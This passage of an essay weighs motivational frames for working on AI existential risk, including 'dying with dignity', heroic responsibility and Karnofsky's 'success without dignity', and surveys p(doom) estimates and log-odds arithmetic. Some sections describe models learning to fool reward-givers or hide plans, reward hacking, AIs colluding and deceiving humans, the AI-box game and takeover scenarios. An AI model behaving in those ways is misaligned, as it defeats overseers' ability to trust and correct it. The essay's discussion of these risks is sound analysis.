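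Wizards of the Coast advises players who can't identify their outs to complicate the game as much as possible, because a messy position gives the opponent chances to make mistakes. A commenter on Ladish's post recommended the opposite for AI, writing "Don't get too clever." The commenter favored promoting alignment research, persuading friends and volunteering for relevant projects, and argued that a complicated scheme, such as a psychological campaign against OpenAI, is as likely to do harm as good. This advice suits AI better, because a losing card player has nothing left to protect, while throwing the world's response to AI into confusion would also confuse the people working on other ways to survive.

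Magic also has only one person playing each hand. A third commenter imagined a hundred people playing to their outs without shared leadership, and expected them to do "a bunch of random stuff that is often at cross-purposes". One group might decide that the only out is for the most careful laboratory to stay ahead, and help it move faster, while another might decide that every laboratory has to slow down. Each could be acting sensibly on its own assumptions while making the other's plan less likely to work. The commenter felt that "playing to your outs" gave an illusion of strategy, and wondered whether people liked the phrase mainly because it was less depressing than Yudkowsky's "death with dignity".

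Ladish replied that he thought the shortage of people trying to come up with good plans was a bigger problem than people coming up with dangerous ones. He mentioned a leading alignment researcher whose motivation had suffered from Yudkowsky's constant predictions of failure. He did not explain how the hundred people should coordinate. Yudkowsky's measure doesn't solve this either, since each person would estimate humanity's log odds from their own model. But Collman thought the word "dignity" at least suggests caution by default, and cautious people who can't coordinate are less likely to wreck each other's work.

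One commenter also objected that making winning the only goal makes it easy to overlook the harm a plan would do. In many games, the worst win is better than the best loss, so a losing player can ignore everything except the chance of winning. But a drastic action that improved humanity's chances by 2% might be worth a lot of pain, while the same action might not be worth it for 0.02%. Someone whose only goal is winning would take it in both cases if it were the best chance available. Ladish wrote in the post that most crazy or violent plans are unlikely to work. The commenter replied that when every plan is unlikely to work, what matters is whether the one most likely to work is crazy.

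Ladish's answers don't address this problem. Dignity points have it too, because raising the chance of survival from 0.02% to 0.04% earns about as many points as raising it from 2% to 4%. Under either frame, people still have to ask what harm an action would do if it failed, and what harm it would do if the bleak forecast was wrong.

### Bensinger's advice to try several frames

Bensinger liked both AI_WAIFU's comment and the post it attacked. He thought each guarded against a different failure, since people may lose sight of reality if they refuse to think about dying and lose their motivation if they think about it constantly. He advised readers to try several attitudes, keep the ones that worked for them, and be very picky about whose advice they took, since they were best placed to know how their own minds worked. He noted that the community already had conflicting advice about whether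 a person's mood should track how bad the world is. Either side could be right for some people in some situations, but people who had not considered the other could take it too far.

*Mental Health and the Alignment Problem*, a compilation of resources last updated in 2023, takes much the same approach. It groups posts on despair by whether they focus on wellbeing or on determination, and reminds readers to check which seem promising for them. Ladish was very confident that "dying with dignity" was counterproductive for him and somewhat confident that his alternative, "playing to your outs", was useful for people like him, but not very confident that it was a good replacement in general.

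This advice works better for motivation than for judgement. People can tell fairly quickly whether a way of thinking motivates them, but they have much more trouble noticing when it has made them too attached to a plan that is unlikely to work. That attachment may harm other people.

Bensinger's other suggestion, in a comment on Ladish's post, partly solves this. Yudkowsky wanted people to face the grim facts so that they would be less tempted to deceive themselves or abandon their ethics, and Bensinger doubted that "playing to your outs" would have achieved that. But he expected that many people who had already absorbed the message would do better work if they thought about outs from day to day. He had gone through a period of mourning and acceptance himself, most memorably in October 2017, and considered it important, but he did not want to stay in that mood while he worked.

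## Heroic responsibility and the duty to attempt the impossible

AI_WAIFU also accused Yudkowsky of abandoning an attitude he had taught his readers. The comment called the post "so antithetical" to the attitude of two fictional characters, Harry from Yudkowsky's novel *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* and the Comet King from a novel by the blogger Scott Alexander. Another reader wanted to be the Harry who builds a rocket to escape from Azkaban, the wizards' prison. These readers had learned the attitude from Yudkowsky's novel and from a group of essays he wrote in 2008.

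### The scene in the novel

The novel retells J. K. Rowling's story with a Harry who grew up learning science. Bullies have been attacking girls at the school, and Hermione tells Harry that the responsible thing would have been to tell Professor McGonagall and let her handle it. Harry replies that this is what someone "playing the role of a responsible girl" would do.

He calls his alternative heroic responsibility. *Heroic responsibility*, LessWrong's reference entry, quotes his explanation that "whatever happens, no matter what, it's always your fault". In his view, following school rules, having someone else in charge, and trying one's best are not excuses. Hermione's job isn't finished until she has done whatever it takes to protect the other girls permanently.

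Under Harry's rule, Hermione can tell a teacher, but if McGonagall does nothing, Hermione still has to solve the problem. Readers who defended the passage took it as a rule that people apply only to themselves. When a colleague lets them down, they say "I was wrong to trust you this much" rather than "you should have gotten it right". Schools and courts still need ordinary responsibility to decide whom to punish.

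A longer explainer on LessWrong, also called *Heroic responsibility*, uses the example of a car dealership. If nobody in the company will deal with a customer's faulty car, the owner has to. The owner also has to act if an employee or an outside agency stops sending out advertisements. Several commenters thought this was just what owning a business involves, and wanted examples of people taking on a problem that nobody expected them to solve. One offered E. D. Morel, who worked for a shipping company in the 1890s and noticed that it was carrying guns and manacles to the Congo and bringing back rubber. He investigated, although it was not his job, and then made it his mission to expose and stop the abuses he had found.

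### The essays on effort

Turner used *Trying to Try* (2008) against the post. The essay warns people not to be satisfied with having tried. It also advises them to start from what needs to be done, which might take three times their life savings, because people who ask what they can do tend to answer with whatever causes no inconvenience, such as the money in their pocket minus the price of lunch.

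Stuart Armstrong objected in the comments that he had tried to be both a historian and a mathematician, had succeeded only at mathematics, and would have been foolish to put everything he had into history. This is a sensible limit on the essay's advice. A person can drop a career, or one approach to alignment, without lowering their standard for what they care about most.

*Use the Try Harder, Luke* argues for persistence through an invented dispute between "George" and "Mark" over the *Star Wars* scene in which Luke fails to raise his spaceship from a swamp. Mark can't believe that Luke would call the task impossible and walk away after one attempt. He wants the film to cut to a month later, with Luke trying for the thousandth time.

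*Make an Extraordinary Effort* argues that persistence is not enough when the method can't work, and that the method has to change. Anyone can strain for thirty seconds to lift more than usual, but straining won't lift a truck. Yudkowsky calls this kind of straining a desperate effort. An extraordinary effort means doing something nobody taught you to do, which others may not understand. Yudkowsky was tired of hearing people say that AI safety work was futile because corporations or armies would build the first systems, when those people never seemed to consider trying for a different outcome.

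He also warned that extraordinary efforts are more dangerous than desperate ones. Someone who strains too hard may tear a muscle, but a creative idea that goes wrong "could blow up the truck and any number of innocent bystanders". He advised people to break rules only when they had an overwhelmingly good reason, and said that even those cases would give them enough trouble for a lifetime.

The last of these essays tells readers to shut up and do the impossible. Yudkowsky uses "impossible" to mean a problem that nobody can see how to solve, rather than one proved insoluble. His example is a game in which he played an AI locked in a computer and tried to talk another person into letting him out, while the other person could win by typing "no" for two hours. Yudkowsky won the first two games, for stakes of $10 and $20, and would say only that he had done it "the hard way". People then offered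 him thousands of dollars, and he won one more game and lost two. He stopped because he disliked the person he became when he started to lose.

The essay asks readers to keep in mind both every reason they can't succeed and a real intention to succeed. It predicts that they will look for a way out of this tension. They might grab the first solution they think of, persuade themselves that the universe is fair and will let them win, or settle for having made an effort.

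### Whether the 2022 post betrayed them

Yudkowsky's essays never told readers to expect to succeed. In 2008 he was already calling it impossible to build a "Friendly AI", his term for an advanced AI that is safe and shares human values, and he thought that anyone who forgot why it was impossible would seize on a false solution. The 2022 post has the same rule against self-deception.

He did contradict himself about the goal. In 2008 he wrote that people who believe they will fail won't hold themselves to a high enough standard, and will "only be trying for the sake of trying". He told readers not to settle for an uncertain chance of success, because that would give them "a surety of having tried". In 2022 he offered dignity points as a remedy for despair, and they are very close to the consolation he had told readers to refuse.

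In 2008 he declined to say how likely humanity was to survive, because any estimate seemed wildly unstable and depended heavily on his own choices. By 2022 he had made his attempt at the impossible and thought it had failed. The earlier essay had acknowledged that people can lose and that losing hurts, and it said they should save this kind of effort for very special occasions. Losing one of the games had "wrecked" him for two days. It seems reasonable to want a gentler standard after losing at something much larger, though that doesn't make it the right standard for a reader who has just started.

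Some commenters thought the novel was irrelevant. Said Achmiz wrote that Harry and the Comet King don't exist, so their attitude has no bearing on what attitude real people should have. He thought this was the correct response, rather than the obvious one that the characters have magic and real people don't. Another commenter answered that Yudkowsky and Alexander had designed these characters as examples of how a rationalist hero ought to behave. Readers could therefore treat them as arguments in story form, and might find them more convincing than the post.

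A novel can describe an attitude clearly, but it can't show that the attitude works, because the author decides whether the hero wins. Harry also doesn't always speak for Yudkowsky. According to a commenter in an older discussion, Yudkowsky had often said that he was sure to endorse only the book's statements about science and rationality and those made by Godric Gryffindor.

### One finished project under both standards

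Suppose a researcher spends two years developing a sound method for detecting deceptive plans inside neural networks. It will probably change nothing, because AI companies are unlikely to use it, and a warning might not stop them even if they did. But it raises humanity's chance of survival from, to use invented numbers, 0.10% to 0.11%.

Under heroic responsibility, the researcher's job isn't finished until the world is safe, which it isn't. "I published a good paper" is the sort of excuse that Harry rejects. The researcher should find out why the companies won't use the method, and either deal with that or work on something else.

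In the dignity frame, this one-tenth rise in the odds counts as about 0.14 of a dignity point, and the researcher can take some satisfaction in that even if everyone dies.

The two standards require mostly the same things of the researcher. Under both, an easy project that only looks like progress earns no credit, and the researcher must not pretend that the method will save everyone. If persuading one company to adopt it would raise the odds further, the researcher should do so. The action with the best chance of saving the world normally also earns the most dignity points.

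The two standards differ on when a researcher may feel that something has gone well, so they make different mistakes likely. Someone counting dignity points might stop at 0.14 points and feel finished. Someone with Harry's standard might discard a useful method because it isn't a complete solution, or take on the company's politics without any talent for it.

Harry's standard has another weakness at very low odds. If humanity will almost certainly die, nearly everyone who adopts the standard will fail by it, whether they worked brilliantly or did almost nothing. The standard can keep a person searching, but it gives them no way to judge afterwards whether they searched well. A commenter on the post objected that dignity exists only in human minds and won't matter if those minds go extinct. This is true of the final result, but people still have to decide what to do next week, and for that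 they need some way to tell good work from bad.

### Soares on working without guilt

Nate Soares had developed a third approach several years before the post, in a series of essays written over nearly a year. The first, *Replacing guilt* (2015), describes people who binge-watch television, feel terrible, and use the guilt to force themselves to work the next day. It also describes others who feel guilty whenever they stop before collapsing from exhaustion. The series is about how to replace guilt with a motive that comes from caring about something.

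*Replacing Guilt*, the collected series, sets a standard as strict as Harry's. It says "we will be measured only by what actually happens", not by how many hours we worked or how good our explanations were. But Soares doesn't blame people for every failure. He says they are mortals who often struggle to follow their own will, so they should learn what they can from the past and then choose the best action now available. He asks readers to admit that they may lose, give up dreams of total victory, and let the state of the world strengthen their resolve.

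Soares is also suspicious of "trying". In *There is no try*, he suggests that people avoid using the word for a few weeks, to help them notice when they are taking concrete steps and when they are only waiting until they can say "well I tried".

Soares's best-known advice here is to detach the "grim-o-meter", the sense many people have that they should feel grimmer as the world gets worse. He compares them to a film detective who becomes more grim and determined as a kidnapped child gets into more danger. That may suit a detective with one case, but a person's grimness has perhaps seven to twelve settings, and the world contains billions of lives. Anyone who matched their mood to the state of the world would be stuck at the maximum, or would swing in response to economic news from China. Soares suggests matching grimness to the work at hand, becoming grimmer when it gets harder and relaxing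 when there is a chance to rest. In his view, a person can look at the bad things in the world, feel cold resolve, and still go on a picnic.

Soares would let the researcher finish the project without collecting points or feeling guilty, then reassess the situation and decide what to do next. This is close to what AI_WAIFU and Turner wanted, since it keeps the original goal and doesn't require anyone to expect success. It also separates caring only about the outcome from blaming oneself for it, which Harry combines. The series rests mainly on what worked for Soares, as he often says.

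### Guilt and exhaustion

One commenter on the dealership explainer described heroic responsibility as "immensely toxic" in a friendship with someone who was credibly threatening suicide. The friend blamed the commenter for not helping enough. The commenter's only way out was to say that the responsibility did not end with them and that the friend had to fix her own life.

Others replied that this was emotional blackmail, and that nobody can impose heroic responsibility on someone else. One called it "a thing you decide on". The world also has countless problems that nobody is going to solve, and it would be absurd if each were one person's job. Defenders give the same answer here, that people choose which problems to take on and then accept responsibility for every part of them.

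This rule is more reasonable than Harry's, but it is a different rule. Harry tells Hermione that she isn't thinking responsibly, which suggests that the duty applies to her whether or not she accepts it. A commenter pointed out that "your friend is the one pushing this on you" sounds like another excuse Harry would reject. The amended rule is also less useful to someone worried about extinction, who can't easily decide that it is somebody else's problem.

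### What one person controls

The reader who compared AI_WAIFU to an inventor set on building a time machine meant that the inventor had overestimated what one person could affect. The reader took Yudkowsky to be telling people where "the battle line actually is", so that they would fight there instead of sending bombers across miles of anti-aircraft defences.

Harry's situation encourages this mistake even apart from his magic. In an older discussion of the novel, one critic noted that wizarding Britain has only tens to hundreds of thousands of people, so Harry can be one of a kind, while in real life there would be several hundred thousand people like him. He also acts as an individual, whereas most large problems require many ordinary people to cooperate. The discussion was partly about nursing, and the critic wanted hospitals to have habits and teams good enough that no patient's health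 depended on one person choosing to be heroic.

A commenter on the explainer made a related point using the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing credit among a group. It gives each member their average contribution over every order in which the members could have joined. If a project needs all three of its members, whoever joins last makes it succeed. Each member is last in a third of the possible orders, and so gets a third of the credit. Under heroic responsibility, each member is responsible for the whole project, so their shares add up to 300%.

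The commenter concluded that heroic responsibility is false as a belief about who deserves credit or blame, but can still be useful as a way of acting. If three people each make sure that a door is locked, at worst they waste some effort, but if each leaves it to the others, the door may stay unlocked. Similarly, if losing any one member would have made a project fail, each member earns the full dignity points for it.

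### Supporting roles

Readers still recommend Miranda Dixon-Luinenburg's essay on the importance of sidekicks to people who dislike heroic responsibility. She said she could happily work as a nurse in Ottawa for forty years, but people kept telling her that she owed it to the world to become ambitious. She thought this was unkind and also mistaken, because heroes work much better with help and too few talented people want to give it. The essay drew more than two hundred comments, including an endorsement and an apology from Yudkowsky.

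Defenders of the idea say that supporting roles need it too, because the most valuable employees get a task done whatever happens, without their manager having to think about it again. But this works only when the manager wants it. Another commenter warned that many business owners dislike employees who take over things the owner wants to control, and that some won't notice when an employee has rescued them. The defence also changes what people in supporting roles are responsible for. They answer for a task someone else chose, and rely on that person's judgement about whether it will help save anyone. Harry tells Hermione not to rely on McGonagall in this way.

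### Many heroes with different plans

The most serious recent criticism is about power. After OpenAI's board tried to fire its chief executive, Sam Altman, a LessWrong user argued that heroic responsibility, or an equivalent idea that didn't come from Yudkowsky, was helping to drive the race to build superintelligence. Each laboratory says it is trying to save the world, and together they are forcing the technology on everyone. If a chief executive believes that the board is obstructing the mission, the same idea seems to oblige them to fight it. Boards, judges and the separation of powers exist because people are biased and some have destructive values, and an ethic that treats "someone else is in charge" as an excuse for inaction weakens all these checks.

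Some respondents doubted that anything like Yudkowsky's idea motivated the leaders of these companies. One thought that Altman in particular wanted power first. This person expected people who really take responsibility to keep working on a problem after it stops being fashionable, and to turn down power that doesn't help them solve it. The respondent thought they might also prefer power with narrow limits, like that of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a report of incoming American missiles to be a false alarm. Petrov's position let him affect one decision, while a billionaire can do almost anything and so attracts many people who want to influence the billionaire's choices.

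Others said that Yudkowsky's version includes ethical limits, since it requires people to win without breaking moral rules or reasoning their way to whatever suits them. Another person suggested adding a rule against actions that some notable group would consider very harmful. The critic replied that nobody had tested this combination, and that it was irresponsible to spread an idea that damages existing safeguards before knowing whether the new ones worked. The critic also pointed out that Yudkowsky had originally proposed building a friendly AI to take over the world and make it safe.

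Nobody in the exchange showed that the idea had changed what any laboratory did, and competition and money could explain the race without it. The argument about safeguards doesn't depend on that history. In the part of his speech that people usually quote, Harry says "whatever it takes" and mentions no limits, so readers have to find them elsewhere in Yudkowsky's work, and those who already distrust their own judgement are the most likely to look.

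## The view that survival is likelier than the post says

Ladish, Turner and AI_WAIFU argued with Yudkowsky about how to work under a forecast of near-certain extinction, but Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, disputed the forecast itself. In 2023 he described a scenario he called "success without dignity", in which humanity handles AI badly but survives thanks to fairly ordinary safety measures and some luck.

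He claimed only that the chance of this was "nontrivial", meaning more than about 10%. His claim covered only avoiding an AI takeover, and other things could still go wrong. He also assumed an unfavorable "minimal-dignity" future, in which the groups worried about misaligned AI barely grow in size or influence and make no very surprising discoveries. Even so, he wrote, "We aren't stuck at the bottom of the logistic success curve". He credited much of his thinking to conversations with Christiano and Carl Shulman, who had both taken part in MIRI's 2021 discussions.

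### Ordinary measures plus luck

Karnofsky's story begins with developers building AI systems that are roughly as capable as people and don't try to take over. He thought this might be extremely hard or might need almost no effort. Developers first train a model to predict enormous amounts of text, then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the behaviour they want. The text may already have taught the model what people mean by a request, so a little reinforcement could be enough to make it act on that understanding. But the model might instead learn to fool whoever gives the rewards, which is less likely if people check each step of its work than if they look only at the final result.

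Karnofsky also listed precautions that need no breakthrough. Developers could train AI "watchdogs" to make the best case that another system is dangerous, and have people examine a random sample of those arguments in depth. They could search hard for bad behaviour and train it away, which fear of lawsuits might push them to do anyway. They might also find a way to train a model directly on its own internal states. That could instead teach the model to hide its plans, but he hoped hiding them would be too difficult for a system of only human ability.

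One developer's safe systems don't stop a careless company from building a dangerous one. But people could use large numbers of human-level AIs to research alignment, test other systems and enforce standards. Others would use similar AIs to build more powerful ones. Karnofsky thought safety research might not have to keep up with that work for long, because a single success could change the situation. The AIs might discover a cheap alignment method that everybody adopts, or demonstrate the danger so clearly that governments bring in strict monitoring. They might become so good at repairing security flaws that people could contain even a very capable system. After that, he expected safe AIs to outnumber dangerous ones and help keep it that way.

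He expected the effort to look like "a dumpster fire", with companies gaming the standards and reckless people working at even the best laboratories. He thought most successful human ventures, including the eradication of smallpox, look like this from up close. A flawed effort can still work, just as a bed net full of holes can still protect someone from malaria.

### The weaknesses he admitted

Karnofsky warned that many readers would find his picture "vague, wishful and wildly unrealistic", and that they might be right. He discussed three main objections. AI systems might shoot past human level before anyone can put human-level ones to work. Training a system to human-level ability might almost unavoidably give it dangerous ambitions, as Soares had argued to him at length. A few dangerous systems might be able to cause a catastrophe even if safe ones greatly outnumbered them. He considered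 all three plausible but thought each was less than 50% likely.

That still leaves a large chance of disaster. If each objection had a 40% chance of being right, independently of the others, all three would be wrong only about 22% of the time. But a person would have to be much more confident in the objections to reach odds like Yudkowsky's. The chance that all three are wrong falls to 0.1% only if each is 90% likely to be right. These figures are only an illustration, because the objections are probably not independent and there are other ways to fail. Karnofsky had not heard arguments strong enough to justify that much confidence, and thought the burden of proof was on people who were nearly certain of doom.

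One commenter agreed about the burden of proof but was gloomier about history. This commenter thought that the companies behind social media and modern food had shown little foresight about the harm they would do, and that humanity had never been in control of its technology. Survival would therefore take "the opposite of a catastrophe", which seemed to the commenter a lot to expect from luck. Another commenter was encouraged by how much language models had learned about human values from text. Someone replied that, however much an AI knows about people's happiness, the challenge is to make it care about that happiness more than a typical autocrat does.

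### What has happened to its assumptions

When Karnofsky wrote, developers used only "tiny amounts of reinforcement learning", which he considered a good sign. He guessed that this would get worse, and it has. Developers now rely much more on reinforcement learning and struggle with reward hacks, in which a model earns a high score without doing what they wanted. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel writes in *Paul Christiano* (2026) that Christiano expects better grading of models' work to help for the next few generations of models, but thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. Karnofsky's watchdogs also work only if AIs don't side with each other against people. Patel's August 2026 interview with Ryan Greenblatt covered recent incidents of AIs colluding and deceiving humans.

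The leading companies have adopted the part of the story in which AIs do the safety research. In June 2026, the researcher behind Resolution, a new nonprofit, told Tom Reed of the 80,000 Hours Podcast that the companies' plans could work, but nobody had a strong argument that they would. He expected a crucial "phase shift" as models surpass human intelligence. Karnofsky's precautions were mainly for systems that hadn't reached that point.

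Karnofsky thought that only months might separate human-level AI from something far more capable, but that a lot of safety work could fit into those months. Christiano now worries that companies couldn't safely take that time, because if one slowed down, somebody might steal its models or methods and race ahead. He said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside the systems of OpenAI and Anthropic, as Constantin reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (2026). He wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they fix this, and admits that his view is not widely held.

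Karnofsky's assumptions were too gloomy in one respect, because people who worry about misaligned AI have gained influence. Christiano now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, and AI companies have even begun to suggest coordinating to slow progress, as Alexander notes in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026).

### Surviving by luck

Karnofsky wrote that his argument was "not meant to make anyone relax", because he thought extra effort achieves most when things could go either way. A later essay on the Effective Altruism Forum is much harsher about relying on luck. Its writer contrasts the Apollo programme, whose engineers planned for remote possibilities, with the world's response to COVID, and thinks alignment work looks nothing like Apollo. The essayist says that making AI more capable attracts over a hundred times as much investment as making it safe, and that companies drop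 their safety commitments when these become hard to keep. The essayist concludes that if humanity does solve alignment in time, "it will happen because we got lucky", and can't see how anyone could put the chance of extinction below 25%.

Karnofsky could accept nearly all of this evidence, since he had predicted a dumpster fire. It shows that people are being careless, but it is much weaker evidence of how hard alignment is. Careless people may still solve alignment if it is easy enough. Nobody knows whether it is, and more careful work would reduce how much luck humanity needs. The essayist's minimum of 25% is also compatible with survival being likely, so it supports alarm but not Yudkowsky's forecast. Nobody would board an airliner with a 25% chance of crashing, and passengers already on one would have good reason to help the crew.

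### Estimates in late 2026

Christiano gave three lectures in Toronto in November 2026. Wells reports in *Driverless* (2026) that he called an AI takeover in the next three years "something like a coin flip" if development continues as rapidly as possible. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, summarises this as a 50% chance that "things end disastrously". Christiano told Patel that the risk for the next year alone was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". He uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems are in charge and people can't stop them. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die, but he would consider a takeover terrible even if they didn't.

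Later that month, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind discussed the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029, meaning a feedback loop in which AIs speed up AI research and soon surpass every human expert. Kokotajlo put this at over 50% and Erdil at around 20%, according to Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Both figures are about when very powerful AI will arrive, so neither is a p(doom). When Patel introduced Kokotajlo as someone who expected AI to kill everyone within a few years, he replied that he did not think people would "probably all be dead in a couple years", though he did think that "probably we will lose control" unless AI companies slow down substantially. The two agreed that even Erdil's figure was high enough for the world to need a serious plan.

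The psychologist Steven Pinker rejects most of this. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), he stands by his claim that "most of the doomer scenarios are preposterous". Alexander has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at between one in five and one in three. Pinker dismisses such figures as "moods with decimal points" (quoted in Robbins, *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, 2026). Alexander answers in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026) by listing several occasions since 2019 when Pinker doubted that AI would improve much and it then did. This is a good reason to distrust Pinker's predictions of how capable AI will become, but it doesn't show where Alexander's percentages come from. Pinker also has a point about how unstable such estimates are. MIRI quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton calling a 10% chance of extinction in 20 years a reasonable number,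 and also saying that he actually thinks the risk is "more than 50%".

The conditions attached to an estimate can matter as much as the number. When Liron Shapira asked Harlan Stewart of MIRI for his p(doom), Stewart wanted to separate the overall chance that superintelligent AI kills everyone from the risk of building it tomorrow with current methods. Christiano's even odds of doom are a warning about a course he is trying to change. Yudkowsky's 2022 forecast already included what he expected people to do about the danger, so the two figures are estimates of different things.

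### How the advice changes with the estimate

Yudkowsky's substitute goal is for people who can't stay motivated by a chance of survival that rounds to 0%. Someone who puts the chance at 50% doesn't have this problem. Improving the odds by a tenth raises a 0.10% chance to only 0.11%, but it raises a 50% chance to about 52.4%. That person can simply hope that humanity survives and that their work helps.

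People who hold this view may still face a milder version of the problem, since very few individuals will change humanity's chances by two percentage points. A researcher's share might be a thousandth of that, which is about as hard to care about as Yudkowsky's 0%. But people in large organisations often work hard for a result they barely affect, as long as the organisation has a decent chance of achieving it.

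The estimate also affects which work looks worthwhile. Karnofsky noticed that people who think only a miracle can save humanity often conclude that almost nothing matters except buying time and finding unexpectedly brilliant researchers. If luck and ordinary measures could be enough, it also helps to communicate well, understand the latest AI systems and have a good reputation with regulators. He suspected that the bleaker view was partly self-serving for people who disliked that kind of work. He expected to enjoy his own work at least as much if he believed in doom.

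At the other extreme, if the chance of survival is 99.9%, doubling the odds raises it only to 99.95%. Someone who holds that estimate doesn't need consoling and might reasonably work on something else.

Many people don't know whom to believe about the odds of survival. Suppose someone gives equal weight to a model in which survival has a 0.1% chance and one in which it has a 50% chance. Their overall estimate is about 25%, which is enough for ordinary hope. If their work would raise the chance of survival by a tenth of its current value under either model, nearly all of the expected benefit comes from the case where the hopeful model is right. They can plan mainly for that case without making a convenient assumption, because they give it only as much weight as they think it deserves.

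The dignity frame could still be useful to them if the odds get worse. Christiano told Patel that the danger had gone from a hypothetical future risk to a severe one within 6 to 12 months, and a person who can work only while the odds look even may stop after a few more changes like that. Caring about whether the work is good, whatever the current odds, protects against this. Soares's advice to detach one's mood from the state of the world does much the same, without requiring anyone to imagine humanity's tombstone. People who are unsure also have a reason to be careful with Yudkowsky's language. If they motivate themselves by repeating that everyone is going to die, they may start planning around a forecast they never accepted.

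## Log odds as a measure of effort, and the case for long shots

Christiano disagreed with most of the factual claims in Yudkowsky's post and disliked most of its wording, but he liked the idea of valuing work in log odds, because people with very different forecasts can use it together. He imagined an enormous success in alignment research. If he had started with a 20% risk of doom and Yudkowsky with 99%, it might bring them down to 10% and 98%. Christiano's risk would have halved while Yudkowsky's barely changed, but the gains in log odds of survival would be similar, at about 1.2 bits for Christiano and 1.0 for Yudkowsky.

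Another commenter compared this to opening a combination lock in the dark, without knowing how many dials it has. Learning that the first digit is 3 gives everybody about 3.3 bits. Someone who thinks there are three dials expects to need 6.6 more bits, and someone who thinks there are ten expects to need almost 30, but they can agree on how much progress they have made without agreeing on the number of dials.

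### What one more bit is worth

They would still disagree about how much that progress improves the chance of survival. These starting points are illustrations, not estimates:

| Chance of survival | After one more bit | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1 |
| 1% | 1.98% | 0.98 |
| 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 |
| 90% | 94.7% | 4.7 |

In Yudkowsky's 2017 dialogue, a fivefold improvement in the odds would have left the drone company's chance of success at 0.0%. The same improvement would raise a project's chance from 15% to about 47%.

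*Defence from extinction and log-odds* (2021) describes the logarithm as stretching out probabilities near zero and one, which helps when a small difference in probability matters a lot. Going from 0.1% to 1.1% adds about 3.5 bits of log odds, while going from 50% to 51% adds only 0.06. But both steps add one percentage point, so they save the same number of lives on average. Log odds are a rough guide to how much progress somebody has made, and the change in probability measures the value of that progress.

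Christiano also gave a reason to expect progress to come in bits. Suppose that humanity survives if the quality of its alignment research passes some threshold T, and that uncertainty about that quality follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with mean m and spread s. The chance of passing the threshold is then 1/(1 + e^(−(m − T)/s)), and the natural log odds are (m − T)/s. Work that raises m by one unit therefore adds 1/s to the log odds, wherever the threshold is.

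This depends on the shape of the curve. With a normal distribution, which has thinner tails, raising the mean by half a standard deviation adds about 1.2 bits if the threshold is at the mean, but about 2.2 bits if the threshold is three standard deviations above it. A pessimist and an optimist who agreed on everything except the threshold would then also disagree about how many bits the same shift adds. Measuring in bits often narrows their disagreement but doesn't reliably remove it.

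### Working hardest near even odds

For small improvements, the gain in probability per bit is the slope of the logistic success curve, about 0.69 × p(1 − p), where p is the current chance of survival. The slope is about 17 percentage points per bit at 50%, 0.7 at 1% and 0.07 at 0.1%. A small piece of work therefore raises the chance of survival about 25 times as much at 50% as at 1%, and 250 times as much as at 0.1%.

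This was Yudkowsky's reason for working hardest when survival seemed about 50% likely. He said he had "borrowed against" his future to do it, knowing he would not keep it up forever.

Suppose a researcher can either do one unit of work in each of two years, or overwork and do 1.5 units in the first year and only 0.3 in the second. Overworking reduces the total from 2 units to 1.8, so it is the worse choice if both years matter equally. But if work in the first year counts 25 times as much as work in the second, the weighted total is 37.8 with overwork and 26 without it.

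It could be reasonable for Yudkowsky, or anyone else, to work hardest while the outcome was most uncertain, even without foreseeing that the odds would get worse. Someone whose estimate is 50% today should expect it to average 50% next year, but it will probably have moved up or down, and a move either way lowers p(1 − p), the rate at which probability rises with log odds. If the estimate is equally likely to become 20% or 80%, that rate falls from 0.25 to 0.16 in both cases.

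Even at an estimate of 50%, however, one more bit can add little to the chance of survival. A later essay on the Effective Altruism Forum distinguishes worlds where alignment is easy, worlds where it is hopeless, and worlds where effort could decide the outcome. Suppose someone gives a 45% chance to an easy world with 99.9% survival, a 45% chance to a hopeless one with 0.1%, and a 10% chance to a world with even odds. Their overall estimate is 50%, but one more bit in every world raises it by only 1.7 points instead of 16.7. They need to know why their estimate is 50% before they borrow against the future.

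Dignity points alone would not have justified Yudkowsky's easing off, because a bit earns the same number of points at any odds. He used probability to decide how hard to work, but recommended counting bits to people who had lost heart. These uses are compatible if people use bits to compare pieces of work and the probability gained per bit to decide how much to sacrifice for it. But a reader who takes that probability seriously may conclude that the work is now worth very little.

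### When the stake is enormous

A very small gain in humanity's odds of survival can be worth having because so many lives are at stake. A researcher who adds one thousandth of a bit to the log odds saves, in expectation, about 1.4 million of the roughly eight billion people now alive if the probability of survival starts at 50%, and about 5,500 if it starts at 0.1%. Both figures are far larger if future generations count too.

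The first figure is still 250 times the second, however valuable humanity's future may be, so a large stake doesn't change Yudkowsky's advice about timing. It does weaken his other reason for easing off, that he could be a little kind to himself if the world was ending anyway. Someone who cares about 5,500 expected lives would still rest to avoid burning out, but would have trouble justifying rest by saying the work no longer matters.

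One commenter thought it would be more dignified to spend the remaining time on other valuable things than to continue with something futile. Bensinger replied that a few years of anybody's enjoyment were tiny compared with the long-term future, and that there was "nothing dignified about giving up prematurely because of an arithmetic error". He thought a 1-in-100 chance of survival was obviously too high for humanity to give up on.

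The standard argument for taking long shots is expected value. *Expected Utility Maximization* compares a charity that is certain to save one person with another that has a 1% chance of saving a thousand. The second saves nobody 99 times out of 100, but it saves ten people on average, so it is the better choice for anyone who wants to save as many lives as possible.

The same reasoning has strange results when the stakes keep growing. In a case from *Expected Value Fanaticism*, the devil offers somebody with one year left to live a 99.9% chance of ten happy years, with immediate death otherwise. He then repeatedly offers ten times as many years for a slightly lower chance of getting them. Each trade looks excellent, but after about 50,000 of them the person has less than one chance in 10^21 of surviving.

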